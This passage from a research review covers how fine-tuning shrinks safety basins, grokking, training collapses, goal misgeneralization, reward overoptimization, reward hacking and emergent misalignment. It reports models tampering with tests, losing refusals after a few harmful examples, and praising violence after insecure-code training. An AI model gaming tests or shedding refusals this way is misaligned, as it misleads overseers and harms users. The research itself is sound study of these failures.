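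Fine-tuning can shrink a safety basin even when the training examples are harmless. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, describe these basins as having sharp edges "with minimal graceful degradation". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 randomly chosen examples of ordinary instructions. Its VISAGE score, a measure of the basin's size, fell from 78.5 to 57.0, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1 to 12.7 per cent. When they chose the examples that produced the largest gradients, the score fell to 48.8 and the share rose to 18.4 per cent. These losses are serious but partial, so a sharp edge along random directions doesn't mean that fine-tuning always destroys safety all at once.

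### Why the direction matters

Random noise is a mild test because it hardly moves the weights in any particular direction. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 251, since the distance grows with the square root of the number of weights. But it typically moves the model only 0.003 along any one direction chosen beforehand, about 1/84,000 of the total.

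For the same reason, random changes to an image seldom fool a classifier, but the gap between random and worst-case changes can be far wider for weights, because there are billions of them.

Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction in which to change the weights, adjusting the change step by step to increase the damage. Along the directions they found, every ability they measured was gone at the smallest distance they plotted, a landscape they call a cliff.

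Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Moving Qwen2.5-7B's weights towards those of its developers' long-context version affected safety in much the same way as random noise. Safety was more fragile when the weights moved towards those of a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions that differed more from the original training data. Training on harmful examples taught the model to begin answers with "Sure, here is", and its refusals quickly collapsed while its scores in maths, coding and general knowledge held up. Chen and colleagues saw a similar split between safety and capability when the weights moved in the direction of training on insecure code, which can cause misbehaviour well beyond coding.

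Such training needs very little data. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, five times each, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, describe the region of weights where a model stays safe as a narrow basin. They found an alignment direction by subtracting the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version, and harmful directions by fine-tuning Llama-2 on 10 to 500 harmful examples. The model stayed safe when they moved its weights far along the alignment direction, but a short move along a harmful direction sharply reduced its safety.

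Their explanation is that harmful directions lie almost at right angles to the alignment direction. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.0006, where 0 means a right angle. But random directions averaged 0.0085, which is also within half a degree of a right angle, and random changes do comparatively little harm. The angle therefore can't explain why a change is dangerous. Harmful training differs from noise because it selects, out of billions of possible directions, one that makes harmful answers more likely.

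A method based on this idea penalises any movement away from the alignment direction during fine-tuning. In tests where a tenth of the 1,000 training examples were harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 17.6 per cent of malicious requests after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty cut this to 4 per cent with no loss of accuracy on the intended task. Part of the benefit may come simply from keeping the weights closer to where they started.

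Sensitivity to direction can also hinder an attacker. Peng and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts tailored to one exact set of weights often failed after a slight random change to those weights. A defender could therefore add a little noise to the weights before each answer, but Peng and colleagues warn that attackers could then design prompts that work on many noisy copies of the model.

### A guarantee for altered weights

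Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much safety fine-tuning can destroy. They borrow the method that certifies images by a vote among noisy copies, but add the noise to the weights instead of the input. Take the model's average safety over many noisy copies of its weights, where each weight receives bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance r, then

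safety after ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(safety before) − r/σ)

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original weights, and fine-tuning shifts the whole cloud. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so their average safety can't differ much. This holds for every direction, including the worst one.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established that with σ = 0.003 the noisy copies respond safely to at least 90 per cent of harmful requests. The formula then guarantees the following:

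| Distance moved | Guaranteed average safety |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further than this. The shortest distance that Chen and colleagues measured was 0.071, for training on harmful examples at a low learning rate. Training on Alpaca moved the weights by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate, and the long-context version of the model was 152 away from the original. The guaranteed safety is practically zero at all of these distances. To guarantee even 50 per cent safety at 0.071, the model would still have to be 90 per cent safe under about 18 times as much noise.

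Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, because most of these distances are well below 251, the total length of the noise that the model tolerates. However, DeepSeek's further training moved one maths model on their list by 359, which is outside the basin. The comparison with 251 is also misleading for harmful training, which moves the model by only 0.071, but that is about 24 times as far as the noise typically moves it in the same direction.

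The guarantee is also limited to the average over noisy copies. A developer could benefit from it by adding fresh noise to the fine-tuned weights before using them, but someone who downloads a model to remove its refusals has no reason to do that.

Wider basins may still help in practice. Chen and colleagues widened them in a small model, with 127 million weights, by adding noise to the weights throughout training. They then fine-tuned this model and an ordinary one on Alpaca. On the kind of text the models were first trained on, the ordinary model's loss rose from 2.94 to 3.49, while the noise-trained model's rose from 2.97 to 3.37. The noise-trained model forgot less, but the experiment measured only text prediction and did not test whether the model refused harmful requests.

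## Sudden changes during training, and grokking

The best-studied sudden change during training is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and learns to generalize only much later.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered the effect in small transformers that learned arithmetic tables. One task was division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. Each number was a separate, arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. The network trained on half of the equations and then had to answer the rest.

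The network got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the equations it wasn't trained on until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the delay. The loss on the unseen equations, which is a finer score, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so anyone watching it would have had good reason to stop training.

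However, grokking is less sudden than it looks on the usual graphs, whose logarithmic scale compresses the later training steps. The rise in accuracy took up most of the million steps, and the long delay before the rise is more surprising than how fast it happened.

The wait also depends heavily on the amount of data. When the training set contained 25 to 30 per cent of the equations in a table of permutations, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the typical time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent would make training take five to eight times as long. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rises at nearly the same time.

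### How a transformer learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 (so 50 + 80 = 17), using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It generalized after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network turns addition into rotation around a circle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. If k is 1, then 50 becomes 159.3° and 80 becomes 254.9°. These angles add up to 414.2°, which is a full turn plus 54.2°, and 54.2° is the angle for 17.

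The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle rather than the angle itself, so it combines them using a standard identity from trigonometry:

cos(u + v) = cos u · cos v − sin u · sin v

A similar identity gives the sine. For every possible answer c, the network then computes the cosine of the difference between the angle for a + b and the angle for c. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

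A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the gap. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues found this method by noticing repeating patterns inside the network. They applied a Fourier transform, which separates a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights that represent the numbers. Only six of the 56 frequencies were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network used five of them. A sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores.

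They then tested the explanation by deleting frequencies from the output. Deleting any of the five raised the loss significantly, while deleting all the others lowered it by 70 per cent. This is unusually strong evidence about how a network works, because the explanation correctly predicted which deletions would raise the loss.

### What changed while accuracy stayed flat

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they defined two progress measures to track it in earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed.

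| Stage | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

Early in training, the network doesn't need the key frequencies because it has memorized the answers. During circuit formation, removing them does more and more harm, which shows that the network increasingly relies on the trigonometric method. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular calculation.) The ordinary losses on training and unseen pairs hardly change during circuit formation.

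The jump comes in the cleanup stage, after the circuit has formed. Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes what is left of the memorized solution. Suppose that on an unseen pair the circuit adds 4 to the score of the right answer, while the memorized solution adds 6 to the score of a wrong one. The 6 shrinks gradually, but the network's answer switches from wrong to right as soon as it falls below 4. If this happens at about the same time for most pairs, accuracy jumps, as it did for the photographs in fog.

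This supports the view that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause. But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and their measures work only for small networks on this task.

### Why generalization comes late

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that weight decay favours circuits that give confident answers with small weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows because it has to store each example, while a circuit that has learned the rule can handle new examples with the same weights. Above a critical number of training examples, the rule is more efficient, and training gradually shifts the network from memorizing to using the rule. Generalization is delayed because the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes.

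The theory made the surprising prediction that a network that has already generalized should lose the rule if it continues training on a set smaller than the critical size, because memorizing becomes more efficient again. Varma and colleagues took networks with perfect accuracy on the full table and trained them further on part of it. When that part was below a threshold size, accuracy on the full task fell to nearly zero. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as they had also predicted.

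They called this ungrokking. It is worrying because it can happen when a network is trained on fewer of the original examples, even if none of them are false or harmful.

Generalization can also be partial. Near the critical size, at least six of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy. Varma and colleagues think the usual transition is sharp because arithmetic tasks have only two kinds of solution. Realistic tasks draw on many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how quickly networks learn them, so performance on those tasks may change more gradually.

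The theory's main weakness is that it relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues didn't use in their division experiment. Varma and colleagues suggest that training somewhat favors efficient circuits even without weight decay.

Another theory, which Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), doesn't depend on weight decay. During an initial "lazy" phase, the network fits its training examples while hardly changing the features it started with. Its output is then nearly linear in the weights:

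f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + J₀(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting weights and J₀ describes how the output responds to small changes in them. Later, in the "rich" phase, the network learns new features that suit the task, and it generalizes.

This theory predicts a delay when the network starts in a lazy phase with features that suit the task poorly. There must also be enough data for the network to generalize eventually, but not so much that the training and test losses fall together. Leaving the lazy phase sooner should shorten the delay.

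In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026), Jiang, Voronin and colleagues tested that prediction on handwritten digits, using a training method that adjusts each step to the curvature of the loss. The delay shrank, but the network's final accuracy was lower than with ordinary methods. They also saw grokking whether the overall size of the weights grew, shrank or stayed level, which counts against any theory that requires the weights to shrink.

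The theories may describe parts of the same process. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast lazy phase followed by a slow drift towards the rich solution, and says weight decay can be seen as triggering or speeding up the transition.

### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a formula for how long the delay lasts when training uses weight decay. If V is the sum of the squared weights, the number of steps between memorization and generalization is proportional, up to constant factors, to

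(1/γ) · log(V when memorized / V after generalizing)

For the simplest training method, γ is the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) multiplied by the strength of weight decay. For AdamW, the method used in most of these experiments, γ is at least that large. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a constant fraction per step, so the time needed to go from the large memorizing weights to the smaller general ones depends on the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes.

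In the experiments, this ratio ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. With γ at 0.001 and constant factors ignored, the delay is about 2,000 steps at the lowest ratio and 3,350 at the highest. Nearly quadrupling the ratio lengthens the delay by only about two-thirds, but halving the weight decay doubles it.

Truong and colleagues tested the formula in 293 training runs. The delay was inversely related to weight decay (R² = 0.97) and learning rate (R² = 0.92), and it rose with the logarithm of the ratio (correlation 0.91). Under the theory, a delay can occur only if the memorizing weights are larger. On a different kind of puzzle, the memorizing weights were smaller, and all 15 runs generalized without a delay.

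Truong and colleagues used the theory to forecast, at the moment of memorization, how long the delay would last. Their forecasts were off by 34.6 per cent on average. That is accurate enough to help decide how long to keep training, but not to predict when the change will come.

The law also doesn't cover every case of grokking. With no weight decay, γ is zero for the simplest method, so the predicted delay is infinite, yet Power and colleagues' network still generalized. Jiang and colleagues' results, in which the weights grew, are also hard to reconcile with a general rule that the weights must shrink.

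### Beyond arithmetic

Grokking can happen outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. They did this by controlling the size of the starting weights (*Understanding AI from the Inside*), so their results don't show that grokking happens in ordinary training.

Language models rarely see the same text many times, so researchers can't just wait for them to memorize a training set. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a delay similar to grokking in models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights. They used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and counted a model as right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

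They then divided the pairs by whether the key phrase from either sentence had appeared word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammar, the 60-million-weight models reached 80 per cent accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. The smaller and larger models generally showed the same pattern.

Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced such long delays. But phrases in the training text probably contain more common words, which could also make them easier, and random divisions can't rule that out. The researchers had also selected kinds of grammar that the models learned neither too early nor too late for a delay to show, and they dropped a sixth that showed none. The study is reasonable evidence that models learn familiar phrases before the general rule, but such a delay doesn't have to end in a sudden improvement.

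*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Catherine Olsson et al., 2022) provides better evidence of a sudden change, which occurs when induction heads form. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If a story has mentioned "Zelda Quint" and the word "Zelda" appears again, the head finds the earlier "Zelda" and raises the probability of "Quint". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records the token that came before each token.

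*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured both kinds of head in five sets of checkpoints from Pythia, the family of small language models in which Baherwani and colleagues also found sharp changes. After about 1.07 billion tokens of training, repeating a random sequence hardly helped the models predict it. By the next checkpoint tested, at about 2.1 billion tokens, repetition improved their predictions by 9.7 units of log-probability, equivalent to making the right token about 16,000 times as likely. The previous-token heads were already forming at the earlier checkpoint.

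The change occurred between the same two checkpoints in all five sets, but the amount of training roughly doubled between them, so the data don't show how sudden it was. The change also wasn't always permanent. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the score for induction heads later fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

### Losing what was learned

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found that a network can also lose its ability to generalize just by training for long enough on the same data. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on modular addition. Both networks memorized their examples, then generalized, and then did much worse on unseen examples while still getting every training example right. Prakash and Martin call this late decline anti-grokking.

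The digit network was trained without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and had collapsed by ten million. Prakash and Martin say both networks fell back to chance, but their graph shows the digit network at about 50 per cent, where guessing would give 10 per cent. When weight decay was added, its accuracy fell less.

The circuit efficiency theory doesn't explain this collapse, because it assumes weight decay and predicts a collapse only when the training set shrinks. Measures that track ordinary grokking, such as the overall size of the weights, didn't detect it either.

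Prakash and Martin propose a different signal that requires no test data. They shuffle the weights within a layer, which should make its weight matrix look random, and check for eigenvalues far larger than a random matrix would have. These outliers, called correlation traps, became more numerous as test accuracy fell. One had appeared in the digit network just before its final collapse, but their number mostly rose during the fall, so they are more useful for diagnosing a collapse than for predicting one.

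Collapses in reinforcement learning can be much faster. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model learning to edit code. In 30 steps, or about half an hour, the entropy of its output (a measure of how varied it is) fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its edits shrank to about four tokens. This was fairly predictable, because the model almost never solved the task, so it had hardly any successes to learn from and settled on short, safe output.

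A training run that has been stable so far can still collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) studied rewards meant to make a model's reasoning shorter. Every setting that also penalized length in wrong answers eventually collapsed, even with a small penalty, and the timing was irregular. Without that penalty, one run stayed stable, but another with a different initialization collapsed midway through training.

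Sometimes a model's performance collapses mostly because it gets the output format wrong. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes a small model whose rewards dropped suddenly when it started confusing the markers that separate a tool request from ordinary text, though its underlying ability was largely intact. Fragments of those markers had been appearing in its ordinary text increasingly often, so an engineer reading the output might have noticed the problem before rewards dropped.

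The reward can fail to warn of a collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studied training without correct answers, where a network is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. In runs that collapsed, the reward rose to its maximum while accuracy fell to chance, because the network gave the same answer to every question.

The paper's theory ranked a collapsing run as riskier than a stable one about 87 per cent of the time, but it predicted far fewer collapses than occurred. One reason is that it assumes training on one example affects the others in the same way throughout training, when this effect changes.

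### When weights move in a straight line

Successful reinforcement learning can be much more regular. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, compared the weights of 13 models before and after such training, using ten training methods. They took the total change in each weight matrix, ΔW, and separated it into simple parts:

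ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part is a column of numbers, u, multiplied by a row, v, and scaled by a strength, σ. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has nearly 17 million entries, but describing one part takes only about 8,200 numbers.

Cai and colleagues scaled up the strongest part of the change to match the size of the full change. Adding only this part to the original model recovered more than 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning. The part changed almost linearly during training, with an average R² of 0.914, so they could estimate the final weights from early checkpoints. This made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96 per cent of the final performance.

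The R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fit that relates thousands of coordinates to the accuracy of far fewer checkpoints can look good by chance. The accurate predictions from early checkpoints are more convincing. Some parts of the models, especially in the attention layers, followed irregular paths. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation, which trains one model on another's output, didn't show the same regularity.

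A model's behaviour can change abruptly even when its weights move steadily in a straight line. For example, it can keep refusing harmful requests until its weights reach the edge of a safety basin, then stop refusing. Linear extrapolation also can't predict a later change in direction. In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the reward of one comparison method collapsed sharply from about step 160. Extending a line through the first 100 steps would not have predicted this.

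### Measures that gave warning in advance

The best-known progress measures could be used only after training had ended. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the five key frequencies, and another training run may produce different ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

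Some general measures can be used without understanding the mechanism, but they often change too late. *ILDR* (2026) points out that the size of the weights usually falls at or after the moment of grokking.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, found a much earlier signal. Xu updated a network on two batches of examples in one order, then in the opposite order, and measured how far apart the resulting weights were. On a flat or evenly sloping loss surface the order makes no difference, so a growing gap means the surface has become more curved.

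This gap rose before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a task with nested brackets. On a task that turned commands into actions, it did so in 11 of 12. For the second task, Xu fitted the formula

warning time = 0.149 · (steps to grokking)^1.18

For a network that groks at step 10,000, the warning would come about 7,800 steps earlier. But if grokking happens after about step 39,000, the formula gives a warning time before training begins, so it can't hold for Xu's slowest setting, which took about 115,000 steps. A very early signal is also of little use for predicting when the change will come, unless its timing is extremely regular.

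A warning is useful only if it rarely appears when nothing is about to happen. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) found that its measure can also be high in runs that never grok, so the paper reports false alarms alongside warning times. Howe tested a general measure that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. It produced false alarms on new runs, and it turned out to detect mainly the changes the experimenters had made to training.

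Howe had more success forecasting induction heads. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the previous-token head formed about 975 steps before the model could copy repeated sequences. Howe predicted that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the head formed, then trained new models to test this. The prediction was right for all ten wider models and for nine of ten models trained on a different artificial language. The best possible rule based on training loss gave only about 50 steps of warning.

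Howe then designed a language in which previous-token heads are useful even when induction heads can't form. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten such runs. When the rule also required an early improvement in copying, it gave no false alarms, and it still gave about 1,900 steps of warning in the runs where the ability did develop. Howe could design this test because researchers already knew how induction heads work and how to prevent them from forming.

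The fixed interval of 825 to 1,125 steps failed when Howe later changed the learning rate. Halving it made the gap between the warning and the ability 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule, based partly on the runs in the new language, worked better. Under this rule, the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning appeared. Its forecasts were correct for all five models trained at a learning rate Howe hadn't tried before.

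## When a model's goals or values generalize wrongly

Developers can usually notice when a model loses a skill, but they have a harder time noticing when it keeps its skills and uses them for the wrong purpose. Researchers have studied this second problem in three settings: a correct reward that leads to the wrong goal, a reward that is itself wrong, and training on narrow harmful data.

### The agent that ran past the coin

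Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only if it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, so it had to learn general skills for avoiding enemies and obstacles.

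When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

The agent had learned two different wrong goals, one in the part that chose its moves and another in the part that predicted future reward. The predictor gave its highest values next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

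When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent skipped it far less often, and more variety helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a similar agent, trained to find cheese in the corner of a maze, kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. A small amount of variety may therefore not be enough for another task.

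An agent can also seem to have partly learned the goal when it hasn't. A coin in the middle of a level is often in the agent's way, so the agent can get it without seeking it. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time, and an agent with the usual training got it only 3.6 percentage points more often. The study suggests that this small difference may come from being better at staying alive.

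### When a higher score stops meaning a better result

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but many rewards are only rough substitutes for what people want. Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the main model to earn high scores from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far.

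Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its score as the true one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its preferences. They then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores, either by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n) or by using reinforcement learning.

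Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. The gain in the true score, R, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimization helps, and β how strongly over-optimization counteracts it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n gains 0.8 at a distance of 1 and 1.25 at a distance of 2.5. The gain falls back to 0.8 at a distance of 4 and to zero at 5.

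Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, although the extra answers increased d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could also predict how high the true score would get. The amount of data did have a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did hardly better than chance.

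Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found much more abrupt failures. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on each reward. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as agents got larger, and in four of those it dropped sharply at a particular size.

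In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged the car they controlled onto a highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway moved faster, but the stopped car made no progress on its journey.

A small change can make stopping the car the best plan. Suppose that 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second if the car merges. If it stops and the other 19 speed up to 21, the average over all 20 is 19.95, so merging gets the higher reward. If they speed up to 22, the average is 20.9, and stopping gets the higher reward. The reward for each plan changes smoothly with the speed of the other cars, but the best plan switches from merging to stopping when they reach about 21.05 metres per second. The experiment instead varied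 the size of the network, and only the larger networks learned to stop the car.

The flawed rewards didn't look obviously bad, because they still rose and fell with the true reward in most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked. The researchers also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50. Each network size needed its own training run, so chance may have affected where the drops appeared, as it did for the small transformers that learned addition.

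### Why one curve bends and another breaks

The smooth curves and the sharp drops are compatible. Gao and colleagues averaged results over a broad range of written requests. A reward model makes different mistakes on different requests, so over-optimization probably spoils some answers early and others late, and the average declines slowly. Pan and colleagues gave each agent one task with one large loophole, so once an agent learned to use the loophole, its behaviour changed in every attempt.

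Another difference is that Pan and colleagues mostly varied the size of the agent, while Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of main model and found about the same amount of over-optimization in both. Gao's team thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but warned that stronger models might, and that this could bring "phase changes that break the trends seen in this paper".

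A developer who sees only the reward model's score will miss even a smooth decline in the true score, because the reward model's score keeps rising after the true score has peaked.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the smooth results to methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. It found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

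Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. If the reward model learned from M comparisons and the KL divergence is at most K, the best possible gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Once K passes log M, further optimization can't raise this limit and may do harm. More data raises the limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the limit by only 41 per cent. The formula fitted the experiments closely, with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent.

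Developers often penalize KL divergence to keep a model close to the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that even with this penalty, the model's score can rise enormously without any real improvement if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer with a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model overrates that answer by 10,000 points. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds only about 0.013 to the KL divergence but raises the average score by 10. The other 999 in every thousand answers are no better than before.

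### How cheating takes over a training run

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. In programming tasks, for example, a model may tamper with the tests instead of solving the problem. When cheating earns more reward than honest work, training makes it more common, and it can seem to appear suddenly even if its odds grow at a steady rate. If the odds that a solution involves cheating start at 1 to 1,000 and double every ten steps, about 3 per cent of solutions involve cheating after 50 steps, 51 per cent after 100 and 89 per cent after 130.

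Real training runs are less regular. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which small models learned to solve programming problems whose tests had loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which the model cheated on at least half of its attempts. Models that cheated more often before training did not always reach this point sooner, and the onset varied between runs with the same settings.

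The researchers could still predict when cheating would typically begin. For each problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a cheating answer and any other answer. It learned how these probabilities change by using data from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights. It then predicted the median onset of cheating for a model with 4 billion weights under eight new sets of conditions, with an average error of 11.3 per cent. Estimates from five real runs under the new conditions were off by 23.5 per cent. But the simulator used problems from the same pool and cheating that the researchers already knew how to detect, so its accuracy doesn't show that it would predict a new kind of cheating.

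In other experiments, reward hacking began slowly or unevenly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the onset as gradual and therefore gives a range of steps alongside its best estimate. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models tried to cheat for about ten steps and failed, then solved problems honestly until about step 25, after which they found a way to cheat that worked and cheating took over. This pattern appeared with all five random seeds. A developer who checked at step 20 would have seen honest solutions and been wrongly reassured.

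Correcting the reward may also hide the problem without removing it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a programming model on flawed tests. The share of solutions that passed these tests rose to 86 per cent, while the share that passed a complete set of tests peaked at 49 per cent around step 100, then collapsed to 12 per cent. Cheating was common by about step 164.

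At about step 180, the researchers switched a copy of the model to a correct reward. Cheating fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps, and later to 3 per cent. But when shown examples of cheating, the model could still explain the trick about as often as before. After 80 steps with the correct reward, the researchers brought back the flawed tests. Within 22 steps, a quarter of the model's solutions were cheating again, a level that had taken 164 steps to reach the first time.

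### From insecure code to bad answers about everything

Bad training can also affect behaviour outside the training task. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers, such as praise for violence or calls to enslave humanity, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

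Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and ran control experiments to find its cause. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough. The misalignment seems to have depended on the assistant giving the code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

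According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an emergently misaligned model can still refuse directly harmful requests, unlike a jailbroken model. A test of refusals could therefore easily miss the misalignment.

### Does the misalignment appear suddenly?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined claims that emergent misalignment appears abruptly and that a little good data removes it just as fast. They report that earlier work by Edward Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, with a matching change inside the model.

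The researchers used the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 and 6,000 financial questions that each had a good and a bad answer. They trained one copy on bad advice, then good, then bad again, and another on good, then bad, then good again. Training changed only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They tried a very small adapter and a larger one.

During training, the researchers repeatedly asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

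Misalignment jumped soon after training on bad advice began. It then seemed to vanish after only 40 examples of good advice, and further training on bad advice didn't bring it back. This happened with both adapters. Taken at face value, this suggested that a small amount of good data could repair a model and protect it from then on.

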